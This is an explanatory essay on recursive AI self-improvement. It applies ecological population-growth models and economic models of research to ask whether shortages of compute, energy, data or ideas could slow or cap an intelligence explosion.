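# Which negative feedbacks could bound a recursive AI self-improvement loop

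## The self-improvement loop and what it means to bound it

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which then help more with the next round. The idea dates from the 1960s, and AI companies now run a partial form of it. Researchers have used AI to find better ways of training neural networks and faster ways of multiplying matrices (Ord, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's recent pace of improvement is about twice its earlier one.

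Writers disagree about how much automation recursive self-improvement requires. Some reserve the term for AI that builds its successor with no human help, while Ord also counts cases in which people still do almost all the work. The wider sense suits a question about limits, because a shortage can slow the loop long before people stop taking part. In this sense, the loop is the whole cycle in which AI helps with research that produces better AI, which then helps more, with or without human involvement.

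### One trip around the loop

Suppose a company wants its next language model to learn more from the same amount of computation. An AI agent reads the results of past training runs and proposes a change, say to the order in which the model sees its training text. The agent writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without, and compares them. Many changes fail. When one works, the agent tests it on a larger model, and the company then uses it to train a full-sized successor. The successor is better at programming and running experiments, so it finds the next change sooner.

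The generation time is the time one such trip takes, from an improvement to the successor that benefits from it. It varies enormously with what is being improved. Ord gives decades for a successor to the light-based process that prints today's finest chips, months for a better training method, and seconds for a change to the software that wraps a model and gives it tools.

AI systems already carry out parts of the loop with little human help. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version; Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents proposed their own hypotheses about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, tested them and shared the findings. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. *Confronting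 the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a trial in which agents took on research questions from unpublished papers written by people. The agents handled the engineering but made poor use of feedback and stuck with approaches that had plainly failed.

### Good's argument and what it leaves out

The classic statement of where the loop leads is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

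The premises do not justify "unquestionably". They imply that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better, and each later gain is half the one before. Each successor is then better than its designer, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first machine.

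Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that Good's argument assumes away diminishing returns and bottlenecks. Returns diminish when researchers use up the easy ideas and the same effort produces less progress. A bottleneck is an input so hard to replace that a shortage of it holds back everything else. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) raises the objection about diminishing returns against a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a system's rate of improvement equals the effort it applies divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. With constant recalcitrance, a system that puts a fixed share of its intelligence into improving itself grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth tends towards linear. The paper rightly concedes that this objection is not decisive, because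 it shows only that an explosion need not follow, and how recalcitrance actually behaves still has to be measured.

### What AI research consumes

Bottlenecks can arise only in the inputs to research. These include people, who choose problems, judge results and still do some of the work in between, and computation, or compute, which has three uses. Training compute is used to train the models that a company releases. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, mostly by training models that are never released. Inference compute is used to run finished models, including the ones that do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

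Research also needs data (the text, code and practice tasks that models learn from) and electricity for all three uses of compute. It needs time too, because if an experiment requires training a model for a week, the result isn't available until that week is over.

The inputs depend on one another. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers can't tell good ideas from bad ones without chips, and that chips sit idle unless researchers have useful experiments to run on them. AI can also act as a researcher, but it runs on chips itself, so a company that adds AI researchers may have to take chips from the experiments those researchers were supposed to run.

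The output is harder to measure. Economists often use algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves. By one simple measure in Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

### Feedback and mere delay

A positive feedback is an effect that grows as a system grows and speeds up its further growth. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound, which is then amplified again. A negative feedback also strengthens as the system grows, but it slows further growth. In a crowded herd, for instance, each extra animal leaves less grass for the others. The self-improvement loop contains a positive feedback by definition. The open question is which negative feedbacks grow alongside it, and how strongly.

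Many obstacles are not feedbacks. Suppose AI capability doubles every year by some measure, and a fire at a chip factory stops all progress for six months. Every later milestone arrives six months late, but once the factory reopens, capability doubles every year as before. Anthropic raises the similar possibility that some outside cause could suddenly reduce the supply of compute or electricity.

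Now suppose there is no fire, but each doubling of capability needs twice as many new chips as the last, while factories make the same number every year. The first doubling takes one year, the second two and the third four. This shortage is a negative feedback because growth itself causes it, and more growth makes it worse.

A fixed quantity can be part of a negative feedback. With a fixed stock of 10,000 chips, 1,000 AI researchers get ten chips each for their experiments, but 10,000 researchers get only one each. Adding researchers therefore reduces the computing power available to each of them. Anthropic reports a modest case of the same kind, in which human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code with Claude's help. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too, so this particular feedback may not last.

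Some cases are hard to classify, such as local opposition to data centres. Cunningham and colleagues, citing *The Economist*, count at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. This opposition is a steady drag if it stays at that level, but a negative feedback if every new data centre makes the next one harder to site. Three months of cancellations are not enough to tell which it is.

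Growth can also relieve shortages of chips and data, because better models bring in more revenue to buy them. This gives the loop a second positive feedback. In the strongest outcome, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This happens only if AI's contribution to research outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

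### Three meanings of "bound"

Bounding the loop can mean any of three outcomes, which differ greatly in the long run. We can illustrate them with a system of size 100 and its proportional growth rate, which is its growth per year divided by its current size.

In the mildest case, growth slows but never stops. A system that starts at 100 and adds 100 every year grows by 100 per cent in the first year, 50 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the tenth, but it still passes any given level eventually. Diminishing returns work this way in economists' standard models, and Ord points out that they can never stop growth by themselves in those models.

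A cap on the growth rate still allows exponential growth. If growth starts at 20 per cent a year, rises by 20 percentage points each year and stops rising at 100 per cent, the system then doubles every year without end. Ord considers a floor on the generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes, a particularly likely cause of such a cap. If each trip adds 10 per cent, one trip a year gives 10 per cent annual growth and one trip a month gives 214 per cent. If no trip can take less than a month, annual growth cannot exceed 214 per cent unless the gain per trip rises.

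The last possibility is a cap on the level. For example, the growth rate could be close to 100 per cent a year while the system is tiny, then fall steadily to zero as its size approaches 1,000.

| Year | Growth slows but never stops | Cap on the growth rate | Cap on the level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 120 | 190 |
| 2 | 300 | 168 | 344 |
| 3 | 400 | 269 | 570 |
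| 5 | 600 | 968 | 966 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 30,966 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 2,100 | 31.7 million | 1,000 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why fast growth today is not evidence against a ceiling. In the third year, the system with a ceiling is the largest of the three, and in the fifth it is almost exactly as large as the one that keeps doubling forever. The trend in the growth rate is more informative, but only when the ceiling is fairly near. With a ceiling of one million instead of 1,000, the same system would grow by 99.99 per cent in its first year, which nobody could distinguish from unlimited doubling.

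The bounds can also take effect one after another. Ord sketches a path on which automation first shortens the generation time, which speeds up growth. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth would hold at a fast but steady rate, and the level would finally flatten out. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data could each impose a ceiling on that level, far below the limits of intelligence itself or still many orders of magnitude above today's systems.

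Whether AI progress is slowing, or has a maximum, depends on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players, but Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, a model's share of correct answers cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the average time it works between mistakes has no such limit.

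### Why look to ecology

Biologists and mathematicians have studied how things multiply under limits since the nineteenth century. In 1838 Pierre-François Verhulst published an equation for a population whose growth slows as its numbers rise, and ecologists have since tested this and later models against counts of real organisms. AI researchers have borrowed from this work. Ord takes the term "generation time" from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) treats the growth of the human population since 12,000 BCE as a possible pattern for the growth of AI, on the ground that human intelligence is the only known case.

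One case is weak evidence of a pattern, and the comparison has an obvious weakness. A deer needs about as much food as its mother did, but better algorithms let an AI system do the same work with less computation, as though each generation of deer ate half as much as the last. Ecology is more useful for suggesting questions to ask about AI: which resource runs short first, whether growth slows smoothly or overshoots, and how a delay changes the outcome.

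Five negative feedbacks are the main candidates for the self-improvement loop:

- Compute may run short if AI systems multiply faster than factories can supply chips to run and train them.
- Energy may run short because each new data centre draws on the same power stations and grid connections as the last.
- Data may run short as models exhaust the good text that people have already written and need practice material that is harder to make.
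- Experiment throughput, the number of tests a company can finish in a month, may lag behind as AI produces ideas faster than anyone can try them.
- Ideas may get harder to find, so that each further doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes more research than the one before.

Some of the evidence on these feedbacks is much more directly about AI than the rest. Population records can show how limits affect living populations, but they involve no AI. Statistics on past research, from farming to semiconductors, show how much effort each improvement has taken, almost all of it human. Experiments can vary algorithms and compute directly, though usually with models far smaller than commercial ones. Company records and staff surveys come closest to the loop itself, but the companies decide what to publish. Counts of chips, power, data and money show how fast these inputs can grow, but not how much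 AI progress depends on each.

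## How ecologists model growth that slows with size

The simplest model of a growing population has no negative feedback in it. If each animal leaves the same average number of surviving young however many others there are, a herd of 2,000 adds twice as many animals a year as a herd of 1,000. In symbols,

dN/dt = rN

where N is the size of the population, dN/dt is the speed at which N changes, and r is the proportional growth rate, or yearly births minus deaths per head. The English economist Thomas Malthus described this pattern in 1798. The solution is the exponential curve N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting size. It doubles every 0.69/r years, so at r = 0.1 the herd doubles about every seven years without end. Ecologists treat this as the default case. *Density-dependent growth*, a textbook chapter, repeats the ecologist Alan Hastings's principle that populations grow exponentially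 unless something prevents it. The models differ in what that something is and when it acts.

### A fixed ceiling

Verhulst's candidate in 1838 was crowding. Suppose every individual lowers the proportional growth rate of the whole population by a small fixed amount s, because it eats food or takes up space that others could have used. With N individuals the proportional growth rate is r − sN, so

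dN/dt = rN − sN²

Growth stops once sN has risen to equal r, which happens at N = r/s. Ecologists call that size the carrying capacity, K. Replacing s with r/K gives the textbook form of what Verhulst later named the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The letter r now stands for the intrinsic growth rate, which the biologist James Mallet defines as the rate of increase when the population is very small. A proportional growth rate that falls as the population grows is an example of negative density dependence. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Populations have growth limits* lists limited food, nesting sites and space among the common causes.

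The ceiling K equals r/s, where r is the growth rate without crowding and s measures the harm from crowding, although the textbook form makes r and K look independent. Raising the birth rate without changing s therefore raises both the ceiling and the speed of growth.

A population with r = 0.1 a year and K = 100,000 grows by 9.9 per cent a year when it has 1,000 animals, or 1 per cent of K. The rate falls to 5 per cent at half of K and 1 per cent at 90 per cent of K. The number of animals added each year rises from 99 to a peak of 2,500 at exactly half of K, then falls to 900 at 90 per cent of K. Someone who counted only the yearly additions would therefore see growth speeding up until the population reached half of K, even though the proportional growth rate falls from the start.

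The curve stays close to an exponential while the population is far below K. A population that starts at 1,000 reaches 2,672 after ten years, compared with 2,718 under exponential growth with the same r. After 30 years the figures are about 16,900 and 20,100, and after 50 years about 60,000 and 148,000.

The exact solution comes from looking at 1/N instead of N. The difference between 1/N and 1/K shrinks at the constant proportional rate r, which gives

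N = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

*Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska, 2025) traces this method to Daniel Bernoulli's 1760 work on smallpox deaths. The curve is a symmetrical S. In the example, the population takes 46 years to grow from 1 per cent of K to half of K, and another 46 to reach 99 per cent.

A constant K also requires a supply that renews itself, as grass does. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska note that yeast in a sealed flask with a fixed amount of sugar reaches only a short plateau and then declines.

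### Early and late slowdowns

In the logistic equation each extra animal lowers the proportional growth rate by the same amount. Nothing in nature requires that. Territorial birds may breed freely until the last good nesting site has gone, whereas a scattered food supply may get harder to find from the beginning. Michael Gilpin and Francisco Ayala proposed a more flexible equation in 1973, the theta-logistic:

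dN/dt = rN[1 − (N/K)^θ]

When θ = 1, this is Verhulst's equation. A smaller θ makes the slowdown start earlier, and a larger θ delays it until the population is close to K. The table gives the proportional growth rate as a percentage of r.

| Size as a share of K | θ = 0.25 | θ = 1 | θ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 90% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 1% | 68% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 44% | 90% | 99.99% |
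| 50% | 16% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 3% | 10% | 34% |

The population adds the most individuals per year when N/K = (1 + θ)^(−1/θ). Gilpin, Case and Ayala state in *θ-Selection* (1976) that this population size lies between K/e, about 37 per cent of K, and K. They also argued on theoretical grounds that natural selection favours a high θ, other things being equal.

An ecologist who studies a population well below K can underestimate or overestimate K. Suppose θ is 0.25, and the ecologist measures growth at 0.01 per cent of K and again at 1 per cent. The slowdown is obvious, but if the ecologist assumes a logistic and extends the decline in a straight line, the line reaches zero growth at about 4 per cent of the true K. Now suppose θ is 4, and the measurements come at 10 and 50 per cent of K. Growth has barely changed, and the same method gives an estimate six and a half times the true K. Early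 data can show that growth is slowing, but ecologists can use them to estimate K only if they already know the shape of the slowdown.

### Larger populations that grow faster

Up to a point, a population's proportional growth rate can also rise with its size, because animals in a very sparse population may fail to find mates and a small herd may fail to drive off predators. Ecologists call this positive density dependence, or the Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who first proposed it in 1931, according to Macmillan. Bradshaw (2026) reports the same pattern in humans for at least a few hundred years before it broke down in the 1950s.

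When the effect is strong, there is a threshold size, m, below which deaths exceed births. A common equation for it is

dN/dt = gN(N/m − 1)(1 − N/K)

where g is a positive constant. With g = 0.1, m = 100 and K = 1,000, a population of 50 shrinks by almost 5 per cent a year and dies out. At exactly 100 it holds steady, though one bad winter could doom it. At 200 it grows by 8 per cent a year and at 550 by 20 per cent. Crowding then takes over, growth falls back to 8 per cent at 900, and it stops at 1,000. In a weaker version there is no threshold, and small populations merely grow slowly.

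Growth in this example accelerates until the population has passed half its carrying capacity. Accelerating growth therefore does not prove that a ceiling is absent or even distant.

Without the crowding term, a model with positive density dependence reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. If the proportional growth rate is 1 per cent a year at a size of 100 and rises in proportion to N, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. No population can be infinite, so the equation must fail before then. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to the human population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

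A much weaker feedback still produces a singularity in finite time. If the proportional growth rate rises only as N^δ, for any positive δ, the singularity arrives after 1/(δr) years, where r is the initial annual growth rate. At an initial rate of 1 per cent, that is 1,000 years for δ = 0.1, compared with 100 years for δ = 1. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) identifies the Allee effect as the source of this behaviour in ecology. The comparison holds only for the accelerating part of growth, because ecologists' models normally also keep the crowding term.

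### Crowding that acts late

All of these equations assume that crowding affects growth immediately. Real effects often take time. A herd that overgrazes its pasture this summer may lose its calves next spring, and hungry juveniles may grow into adults that bear fewer young. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson put such a delay, τ, into the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(t)[1 − N(t − τ)/K]

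A population's current growth depends on how crowded it was τ years ago. When the population reaches K, it keeps growing because its growth still depends on an earlier, smaller size. It stops growing τ years after passing K, when it is already above K. It then shrinks until τ years after it has fallen back past K, which leaves it below K.

Whether these swings fade or persist depends on r multiplied by τ. Close to K, let n be the distance of the population above or below K. Hutchinson's equation then reduces to

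dn/dt = −r n(t − τ)

Could n swing in a steady wave, neither growing nor fading? In any such wave, the slope at each moment equals minus a constant times the wave's height a quarter of a cycle earlier, and the constant is 2π divided by the length of the cycle. The wave therefore solves the equation if τ is a quarter of a cycle and r equals 2π/4τ. Rearranged, this is

rτ = π/2 ≈ 1.57

When rτ is below 1.57, the swings die away, and below about 0.37 the population approaches K without overshooting. Above 1.57 the population cycles permanently, and the cycles grow quickly as rτ increases. At rτ = 2, the peaks are about 40 times as high as the troughs.

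Because the condition depends on the product of the growth rate r and the delay, a delay that is harmless in a slow-growing population can destabilise a fast-growing one. Lasting cycles need a delay of nearly 16 years when r = 0.1 a year, but 19 months is enough when r = 1 a year.

In a cycling population, K is the average size rather than the maximum. The population returns to its starting size after each full cycle, so its proportional growth rate must average zero, which requires N to average K. The limit on the peak is much looser. The population cannot grow faster than r during the delay τ after it passes K, so its peak cannot exceed K times e^(rτ), or 4.8 times K when rτ is 1.57.

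### A ceiling that moves

The carrying capacity, K, can also change because the population changes. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska give the example of mammoths that rising seas cut off on an island near the west coast of North America. Their descendants evolved to as little as a tenth of their ancestors' weight, so the same vegetation could feed more of them. People raise K far more deliberately, by irrigating land and breeding better crops.

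The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen modelled this in *Population Growth and Earth's Human Carrying Capacity* (1995). With P for the population, his equations are

dP/dt = rP(K − P)

dK/dt = c dP/dt

Cohen's first equation is a logistic equation without the usual division by K, as Miller points out in *Population growth and the earth's human carrying capacity*, a university worksheet on the model. The proportional growth rate is therefore r(K − P), or r times the spare capacity, so r is not the intrinsic growth rate. The second equation adds c units of capacity for every extra person. Cohen named c after the Marquis de Condorcet, the Enlightenment philosopher who expected human ingenuity to overcome every obstacle to progress. Miller illustrates the idea with George Bush's remark that every human being "represents hands to work, and not just another mouth to ...".

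The second equation implies that K = K₀ + c(P − P₀), where K₀ and P₀ are the starting values. Putting this into the first gives

dP/dt = rP[(K₀ − cP₀) − (1 − c)P]

If c is below 1, each person adds less capacity than they use, so spare capacity shrinks as the population grows, and growth is logistic with a ceiling at (K₀ − cP₀)/(1 − c). If c equals 1, each person adds as much capacity as they use, so spare capacity stays constant and growth is exponential. If c is above 1, spare capacity grows with the population, so growth is faster than exponential and the modeled population becomes infinite in a finite time (a finite-time singularity).

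In this example, P starts at 100, K starts at 200, and r is set so that growth begins at 5 per cent a year. Each cell gives K, followed by the proportional growth rate.

| Population | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 200; 5% | 200; 5% | 200; 5% |
| 200 | 250; 2.5% | 300; 5% | 350; 7.5% |
| 300 | 300; 0% | 400; 5% | 500; 10% |
| 1,000 | never reached | 1,100; 5% | 1,550; 27.5% |

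With c = 1.5, the population becomes infinite after 28 years. Small differences in c matter near 1, because the population levels off at 10,100 if c = 0.99 but has no ceiling if c = 1.01. Yet when these two populations have doubled to 200, their growth rates are still close, at 4.95 and 5.05 per cent a year.

DASIL, a data-analysis group at Grinnell College, considers a value of c between 0 and 1 the most realistic for humans. Its example of a value above 1 is a society in which doctors cure diseases better when more of them work together. A negative c means that each extra person reduces capacity. The equation then implies that the population shrinks if P already exceeds K and otherwise grows towards a lower ceiling. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska write that the population diminishes, which is true only in the first case.

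c is unlikely to stay constant for centuries, so Cohen also tried c = L/P, where L is a constant he named after the economist John Stuart Mill. Each extra person then adds less capacity than the one before. The proportional growth rate rises while P is below L (c > 1), peaks at P = L, and falls once P passes L (c < 1). Cohen set L at 3.7 billion, roughly the world population in 1970, and with his starting values the population levels off at about 15.5 billion. L therefore can't be the maximum possible population in his figures, although *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* interprets it that way.

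The blog post *We've Seen Our Carrying Capacity … And It Is Us* (2014) reports that Cohen called the model a "mathematical cartoon", and finds that the model matches population estimates since the year 1 much better than a logistic with fixed K. With Cohen's values, however, the model's growth rate peaks at just under 1 per cent a year, whereas Cohen says the real rate reached 2.1 per cent in the late 1960s.

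Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, objects that capacity can never be lost in this version. In his revised model, consumption reduces capacity, and this effect rises more than in proportion to the population, so beyond some size each extra person can lower K. He also objects that Cohen's r is nearly seven orders of magnitude below human biological growth rates. This objection is weaker because Cohen's r must be multiplied by K − P to give a growth rate, and its value depends on whether one counts people singly or in billions.

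Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, makes the more basic objection that "carrying capacity" (K) is a mathematically meaningless term when growth is faster than exponential. He derives the same equation without K by assuming that knowledge and technology grow with the population and raise its growth rate. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska run into the same difficulty, getting a negative K when they use Verhulst's formula to describe human population growth from about 700 to 1966.

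Yakovenko is right that population counts alone can't distinguish a receding ceiling from people helping one another to multiply. If c is constant, K drops out of Cohen's equations, and the same curve fits both explanations. Telling them apart takes separate evidence about K, such as measurements of food supply or farmland. That evidence also matters for forecasts, because c could fall below 1 before growth visibly slows.

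Carrying capacity, K, may also depend on the population's past size. In *Punctuated evolution due to delayed carrying capacity* (2009), the population can build up or destroy capacity after a delay. The population can then stagnate for long periods between bursts of rapid change, so a plateau is not necessarily the final limit.

In a model of AI self-improvement, N could be the amount of AI research labour and K the amount that the available chips, electricity and data can support. Cohen's c would be the amount of new capacity that each extra unit of labour creates.

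## How economists model AI that speeds up AI research

In Cohen's population model, growth accelerates when each extra person adds more capacity than they use. Economists' models of AI research have a similar threshold. Progress accelerates if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

### Research by people

The models start from an equation for human research. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, wanted to correct earlier models in which an economy with more researchers grows permanently faster, a prediction that he found inconsistent with the history of industrialised countries. In Ord's notation, the equation is

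dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Jones used A for technology in general, but here it stands for algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work and the difficulty of coordinating many researchers. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent.

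The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the proportional growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ A^(−β)

With β = 0.5 and a constant staff, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 29 per cent, a negative feedback that slows growth but never stops it.

A growing staff can offset the slowdown. If the staff grows at a steady rate n, L^λ grows at λn, and the growth rate of A settles at λn/β, where the two effects cancel. A therefore doubles λ/β times for each doubling of the staff, or 1.2 times if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth, which limits how fast the number of researchers can rise.

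### AI in place of the researchers

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Ord sets L equal to CA, where C is the compute that runs the AI researchers. If each one needs half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many. Substituting CA for L gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the proportional growth rate becomes δC^λ A^(λ−β).

With compute fixed, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the next idea harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises only if λ/β exceeds 1, in which case the model reaches a finite-time singularity. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 the growth rate keeps falling.

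Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply this condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. They argue that software improvements alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion, even though chips take a long time to design and manufacture, as sceptics often point out. They therefore hold hardware constant from the moment AI can do all AI research. A software intelligence explosion then occurs if λ/β exceeds 1.

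Substituting CA for L assumes that training and running a model become more efficient at the same rate. A measures how efficiently a company can train a model to a given standard, but the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently the company can run one. Forethought estimates that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months, so the substitution is reasonable for now. Ord adds that the equation describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since a company could also use the research to make its AI more intelligent.

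### Two cases that start alike

In this example, β = 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes six months. If λ = 0.6, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, so the second lasts 5.6 months and the third 5.2. If λ = 0.4, each takes about 7 per cent longer, so the second lasts 6.4 months and the third 6.9. The table gives the total time in months, with a human staff of constant size for comparison.

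| Doublings of A | AI researchers, λ = 0.6 | AI researchers, λ = 0.4 | Constant human staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 17 | 19 | 26 |
| 5 | 26 | 35 | 67 |
| 10 | 45 | 84 | 449 |
| 20 | 67 | 251 | 14,818 |

With λ = 0.6, A doubles infinitely many times in about 90 months, so the model reaches infinity at that point. With λ = 0.4, the first ten doublings take seven years and the next ten take another 14. If A starts at 1 and t is the time in months, A equals (1 + t/84)^10, so it still eventually passes any level.

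After a year, A has grown 4.2-fold in the accelerating case and 3.8-fold in the slowing one. Nobody could reliably detect that difference today. Forethought cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubles about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months.

The acceleration must stop before month 90, but the model could still be useful until it does. Ord points out that a curve this steep can cover a huge range of capabilities in a short time. If a ceiling allowed 40 doublings, or a trillionfold improvement, the system would come close to it around month 84.

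### What past growth can say about the future

Economists can use the formula for human research to estimate λ/β from history, by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research effort. If A had doubled twice for every doubling of effort, λ/β would be 2. Forethought compares the pace of software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and concludes that λ/β is probably above 1, though the measurements are disputed.

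Progress could be extremely fast even if the condition for acceleration isn't met. Forethought expects that soon after AI can do all the research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. With λ = 0.4, a hundredfold increase in research labour makes progress 6.3 times as fast, so a company used to A doubling every six months would see the next doubling in about a month. With β = 0.5, each doubling would then take 7 per cent longer than the last. In the model, A would improve a hundred-million-fold over about six years before a doubling took six months again.

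Forethought considers two obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. Fixed compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs, so both could keep getting faster. This argument holds only if the experiments can stay the same size as the models improve.

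The estimate from history also assumes that λ stays the same when the number of researchers grows enormously. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that a constant λ allows progress at any speed, given enough researchers. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. He therefore limits useful research effort to whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and coordinating their work, such as the agent teams Anthropic developed.

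If this coordinating technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, λ/β still determines the outcome. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it can sustain at most exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once, and the rate then stays capped. A historical λ/β below 1 therefore still implies that software can't explode on fixed inputs, but a value above 1 no longer implies that it will. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast coordination can improve, so this objection weakens Forethought's forecast without supporting the opposite one.

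### When AI does only some of the tasks

The modern way of modelling the stages between AI doing none of the research and doing all of it comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and increase the machines' share over time. In their main case, the tasks can't easily replace one another, so the ones that still need people slow research as a whole. More generally, they conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential but hard to improve.

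A single wave of automation then raises the level of technology but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, as long as ideas get harder to find.

Continual automation has a larger effect because it keeps concentrating researchers on fewer tasks. Suppose 1,000 researchers share 100 tasks, ten to a task, and every year machines take over 10 per cent of the remaining tasks. After ten years the researchers have 35 tasks left, with 29 people on each, and after 20 years they have 12 tasks, with 82 people on each. Research effort grows exponentially even though the number of researchers stays the same. Aghion and colleagues show that technology then grows faster than before, but at a constant rate.

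When machines can do every research task, the model by Aghion and colleagues reaches a singularity if β is below 1. This is the same condition as in Ord's equation, with λ = 1 because their model leaves out duplicated effort. In their model the number of machines rises because a richer economy can buy more of them, whereas in Ord's equation the number of AI researchers rises because each needs less computation. Aghion and colleagues also find that if tasks can replace one another more easily, a singularity is possible when machines do only half the tasks in research and in the production of goods.

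Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. Aghion and colleagues distinguish explosions in which output becomes infinite at a finite date from milder ones in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. Ord shows that AI research could follow the milder pattern if the speed of improvement, dA/dt, were proportional to A log A rather than to a power of A. Each doubling of A would then raise the growth rate by a fixed amount, rather than by a fixed percentage as under a power of A. Successive doublings would take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a unit of time, and the sum of this series grows without limit, so A would never become infinite at a finite date. Economists find a power of A convenient, but nobody has shown that AI research follows one when λ/β is above 1.

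### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to build a condition that applies while people and AI share the research. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent.

In Jones's equation, when A rises by 1 per cent, the speed of improvement, dA/dt, rises by 1 − β per cent. AI adds a loop in which a higher A makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add up. If the total exceeds 1, the speed of improvement rises by a larger percentage than A, so the proportional growth rate of A rises.

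Suppose, for example, that β is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in A makes AI 2 per cent more capable on some scale, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.2 per cent. The core loop has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, the total is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and growth slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 0.2 per cent rises to 0.3, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. These are the two cases in the table above, because λ is the strength of the core loop when AI does all the research.

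Elasticities can change, so a total above 1 now doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate later. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose training needs two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and making it 100 times as efficient reduces the total to 50.5. However much AI improves this process, overall efficiency will less than double. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is already close to its natural limit. If low-level code already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed.

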